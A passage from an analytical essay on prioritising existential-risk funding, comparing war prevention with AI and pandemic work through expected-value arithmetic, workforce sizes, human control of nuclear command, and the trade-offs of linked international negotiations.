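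Some of the uncertain numbers matter much more than others. If war triples the AI risk, replacing the 30 per cent chance of war with Clare's 45 per cent or the Samotsvety forecasters' 23.5 per cent changes the saving through AI only to 0.24 or 0.16 points respectively. Changing the multiplier from 3 to 1.5 cuts that saving by almost two-thirds. But at ten times the cost, no multiplier could make war prevention the better choice. Even if AI and pandemic catastrophes could happen only during a war, the project would save about 0.77 points, or 0.08 per billion dollars. A funder who accepts the other figures should therefore investigate the costs before paying for better estimates of the multiplier.

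War prevention could also backfire. Clare notes that some researchers think larger nuclear arsenals make great power wars less likely but smaller wars more likely. Suppose a policy has a 60 per cent chance of reducing the danger of war and a 40 per cent chance of increasing it by the same amount. Its average benefit is a fifth of what it would be if the policy were certain to help.

So far the comparison has included only existential risk. The Second World War killed about 66 million people, so cutting the chance of another war that deadly by 1.5 percentage points would save about a million lives on average. Someone who put the AI risk at 0.1 per cent instead of 10 per cent would expect the AI project to save about 400,000 people alive today, assuming that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. That person should choose war prevention if the two projects cost the same, but not if war prevention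 costs ten times as much.

### How crowded the work already is

Clare estimates that about 13,000 people work on the most important issues in great power war, mostly in the US government. An older estimate puts the number working on existential risk from AI at 400. If each doubling of a workforce achieves the same improvement, one more person adds about 32 times as much to progress in the smaller group as in the larger one. The AI figure is out of date, but even with 4,000 people the difference would be more than threefold. A funder shouldn't multiply this ratio by Clare's factor of ten, since his guess about difficulty may already allow for how many people work on war.

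Ord suggests that if nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, the world should divide its resources in proportion to the size of each risk. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that neither Ord nor the original source proves this rule. The rule does follow if each doubling of spending on any risk removes the same fraction of that risk. An extra dollar then reduces a risk in proportion to its size divided by current spending on it, and the best division makes that ratio equal for every risk. On Ord's figures, AI would receive three times as much as engineered pandemics.

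The critique also argues that some risks are probably easier to reduce than others. Work on pandemics mostly needs engineering and regulation, whereas researchers understand much less about how to control advanced AI. If doubling spending removed three times as large a fraction of the pandemic risk as of the AI risk, the two should get equal budgets.

A small funder doesn't need to match the ideal division of spending in its own giving. Ord advises moving the world's spending towards that division, so a donor could reasonably give nothing to war prevention while agreeing that the world should spend a great deal on it.

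### Shared conditions and places where two risks meet

Improving relations between the United States and China is one way to reduce several risks at once. It could make war less likely, and it could make AI agreements easier to reach even if there was no danger of war. But better relations can also have bad effects, as the coal deal between the two governments in September 2026 showed. Specialised work, such as screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, has fewer side effects and continues to help if relations get worse.

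Keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions would reduce the risk of AI errors leading to nuclear war. If such errors account for a tenth of Ord's assumed 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war, and reliable human control would prevent half of them, it would reduce the chance of such a war by 0.25 percentage points. On Ord's figures, that removes only 0.005 points of existential risk, a hundredth of what the AI project removes. But if the war would kill 5 billion people, as Xia and colleagues estimated for their largest case, human control would save 12.5 million lives on average. An official responsible for people alive today should therefore value it much more than a funder who counts only existential risk.

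It should also require little change, since most nuclear-armed states already say that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Yet they have been unwilling to accept this as an international demand. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control of nuclear command systems (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). India withheld its support, but in October 2026 it told the UN that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

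The American objection may have been mainly to international control of AI and had little to do with nuclear weapons. The US delegation said that a companion resolution on military AI risked leading to a "global governance regime" for the technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the vote on nuclear command as consistent with that view. If so, a promise between a few nuclear powers has a better chance than a UN text that looks like a step towards controlling AI in general.

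### Broad and narrow interventions

Advocates of improving the long-term future have debated a similar choice for years. Beckstead's *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013) asked whether it is better to prepare for specific challenges or to improve humanity's capacity to deal with many possible ones. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* points out that "broad" can mean either that an action takes many steps to produce its benefit or that it could help through many separate paths. Promoting peace is broad in both senses, while giving out bed nets against malaria is narrow in both.

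Each extra step a plan needs makes it less likely to succeed. If it needs five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of working, it succeeds about a third of the time. Having more than one path to success helps, since ten independent paths with a 10 per cent chance each give a 65 per cent chance that at least one works. But the paths from a peace project are not independent, because they all fail if the project does not reduce tension between states.

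The usual argument for broad work is historical. Beckstead argues that someone in 1500 who wanted people in the future to communicate quickly over long distances would have done more good as a teacher than by sketching telephones. Gwern Branwen adds that someone worried about human extinction in 1500 might have spent a lifetime studying the Devil, when contributing to science or trade would have helped more.

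Ord replies that most existential risk today comes from technologies invented since the mid-twentieth century, so people can now work on those dangers directly. He also says that broad work receives tens of thousands of times as much funding as narrow work, which makes extra money for narrow work more valuable even to people who disagree somewhat about the merits of the two approaches.

Ord's reply is convincing for AI and engineered pandemics, because researchers can already study the systems and techniques involved. It is weaker for unforeseen dangers, whose risk he puts at 1 in 30 this century, because nobody can design a specific safeguard against them. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests building AI tools that improve how institutions make decisions and coordinate, a broad approach that might help with such dangers.

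*A critique of The Precipice* recommends investing in resilience, such as supplies of food, water and medicine that could keep some people alive after any disaster. This approach covers many dangers but needs few steps to work. It would help after a nuclear war or an unforeseen collapse, but stored food would give little protection against an AI system trying to kill the survivors.

The underlying philosophical question, whether few or many kinds of action do much for the far future, is also open. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments support only the view that few do, but they reach no firm conclusion about which view is more plausible.

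### Linked and separate negotiations

Officials who negotiate with the same government about several problems also have to decide whether to link them. Linking can make a deal possible if each side cares most about a different problem. Suppose a climate treaty is worth 3 to Europe and −1 to Russia, while a trade concession is worth 3 to Russia and −1 to Europe. Russia would reject the treaty on its own and Europe would reject the concession, but both gain 2 by accepting them together.

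The European Union and Russia made roughly this exchange in May 2004. After the United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting greenhouse gases, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. The EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and in return Russia agreed to ratify Kyoto faster (VOA's *Russia, EU Agree on WTO Entry Terms*, 2004). President Putin denied any link, but said that the EU "has met us halfway" on trade and that this was bound to help (Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid*). Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it took effect in February 2005. Russia might have joined eventually anyway, because its emissions had fallen so far since 1990 that it needed to do little to comply.

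Linking issues can also let one dispute hold up work on all the others. In 2022, China broke off climate talks with the United States because the speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan, although the two countries had no new disagreement about the climate. China also suspended several military contacts and cooperation on illegal drugs.

Putting many countries in one negotiation creates a similar danger. In November 2026, the 128 members of a UN convention on conventional weapons met to discuss autonomous weapons, but Russian procedural objections forced them to cancel several formal meetings (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)). They agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but did not promise to make it binding, although about 100 countries wanted rules. They also failed to review how members were carrying out the existing convention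 (Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026)).

If two agreements each have a 40 per cent chance of success, separate talks produce 0.8 agreements on average. A package produces both or neither, so it needs more than a 40 per cent chance of success to beat that average. If there is also a 30 per cent chance that an unrelated quarrel would stop the package but not the separate talks, the package needs more than a 57 per cent chance of success when no quarrel occurs.

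Linkage is therefore most useful for single actions that governments can exchange, such as ratifying a treaty. It is badly suited to services that have to work during a crisis. The United States and China agreed on their AI incident channel at a summit mainly about trade, but the channel will be little use if either side closes it whenever the two countries quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan.

### Common errors

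People who take dependence seriously can easily count the same benefit twice, because risk factors overlap. One sign of double counting is that the claimed benefits add up to more than the total risk. If ten organisations each claimed to remove 2 percentage points of existential risk, their claims would total 20 points, more than the 16.7 that Ord estimates for all risks combined.

Others decide that everything is connected and stop ranking projects. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord worried that attention to risk factors could make the effort to reduce existential risk "too diffuse". Better education might make humanity slightly safer, for instance, but so many things affect education that one more project would contribute very little. People who can't name a plausible project they would refuse to fund have made this mistake.

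It is a mistake to ignore links between risks because they are hard to measure. One sign of this is a zero in a calculation where evidence is missing. For example, leaving war out of an estimate of AI policy's benefits amounts to guessing that war doesn't affect them. Trying several multipliers for war's effect takes a few minutes and shows whether leaving it out could change the decision.

Some people postpone specific safeguards until governments have ended their rivalry or reformed the international system. Their plans typically include nothing that anyone could finish before the danger arrives. If advanced AI came in 2032, as forecasters on Metaculus expected in July 2026, and world government came in 2150, a safeguard that depended on world government would be 118 years late.
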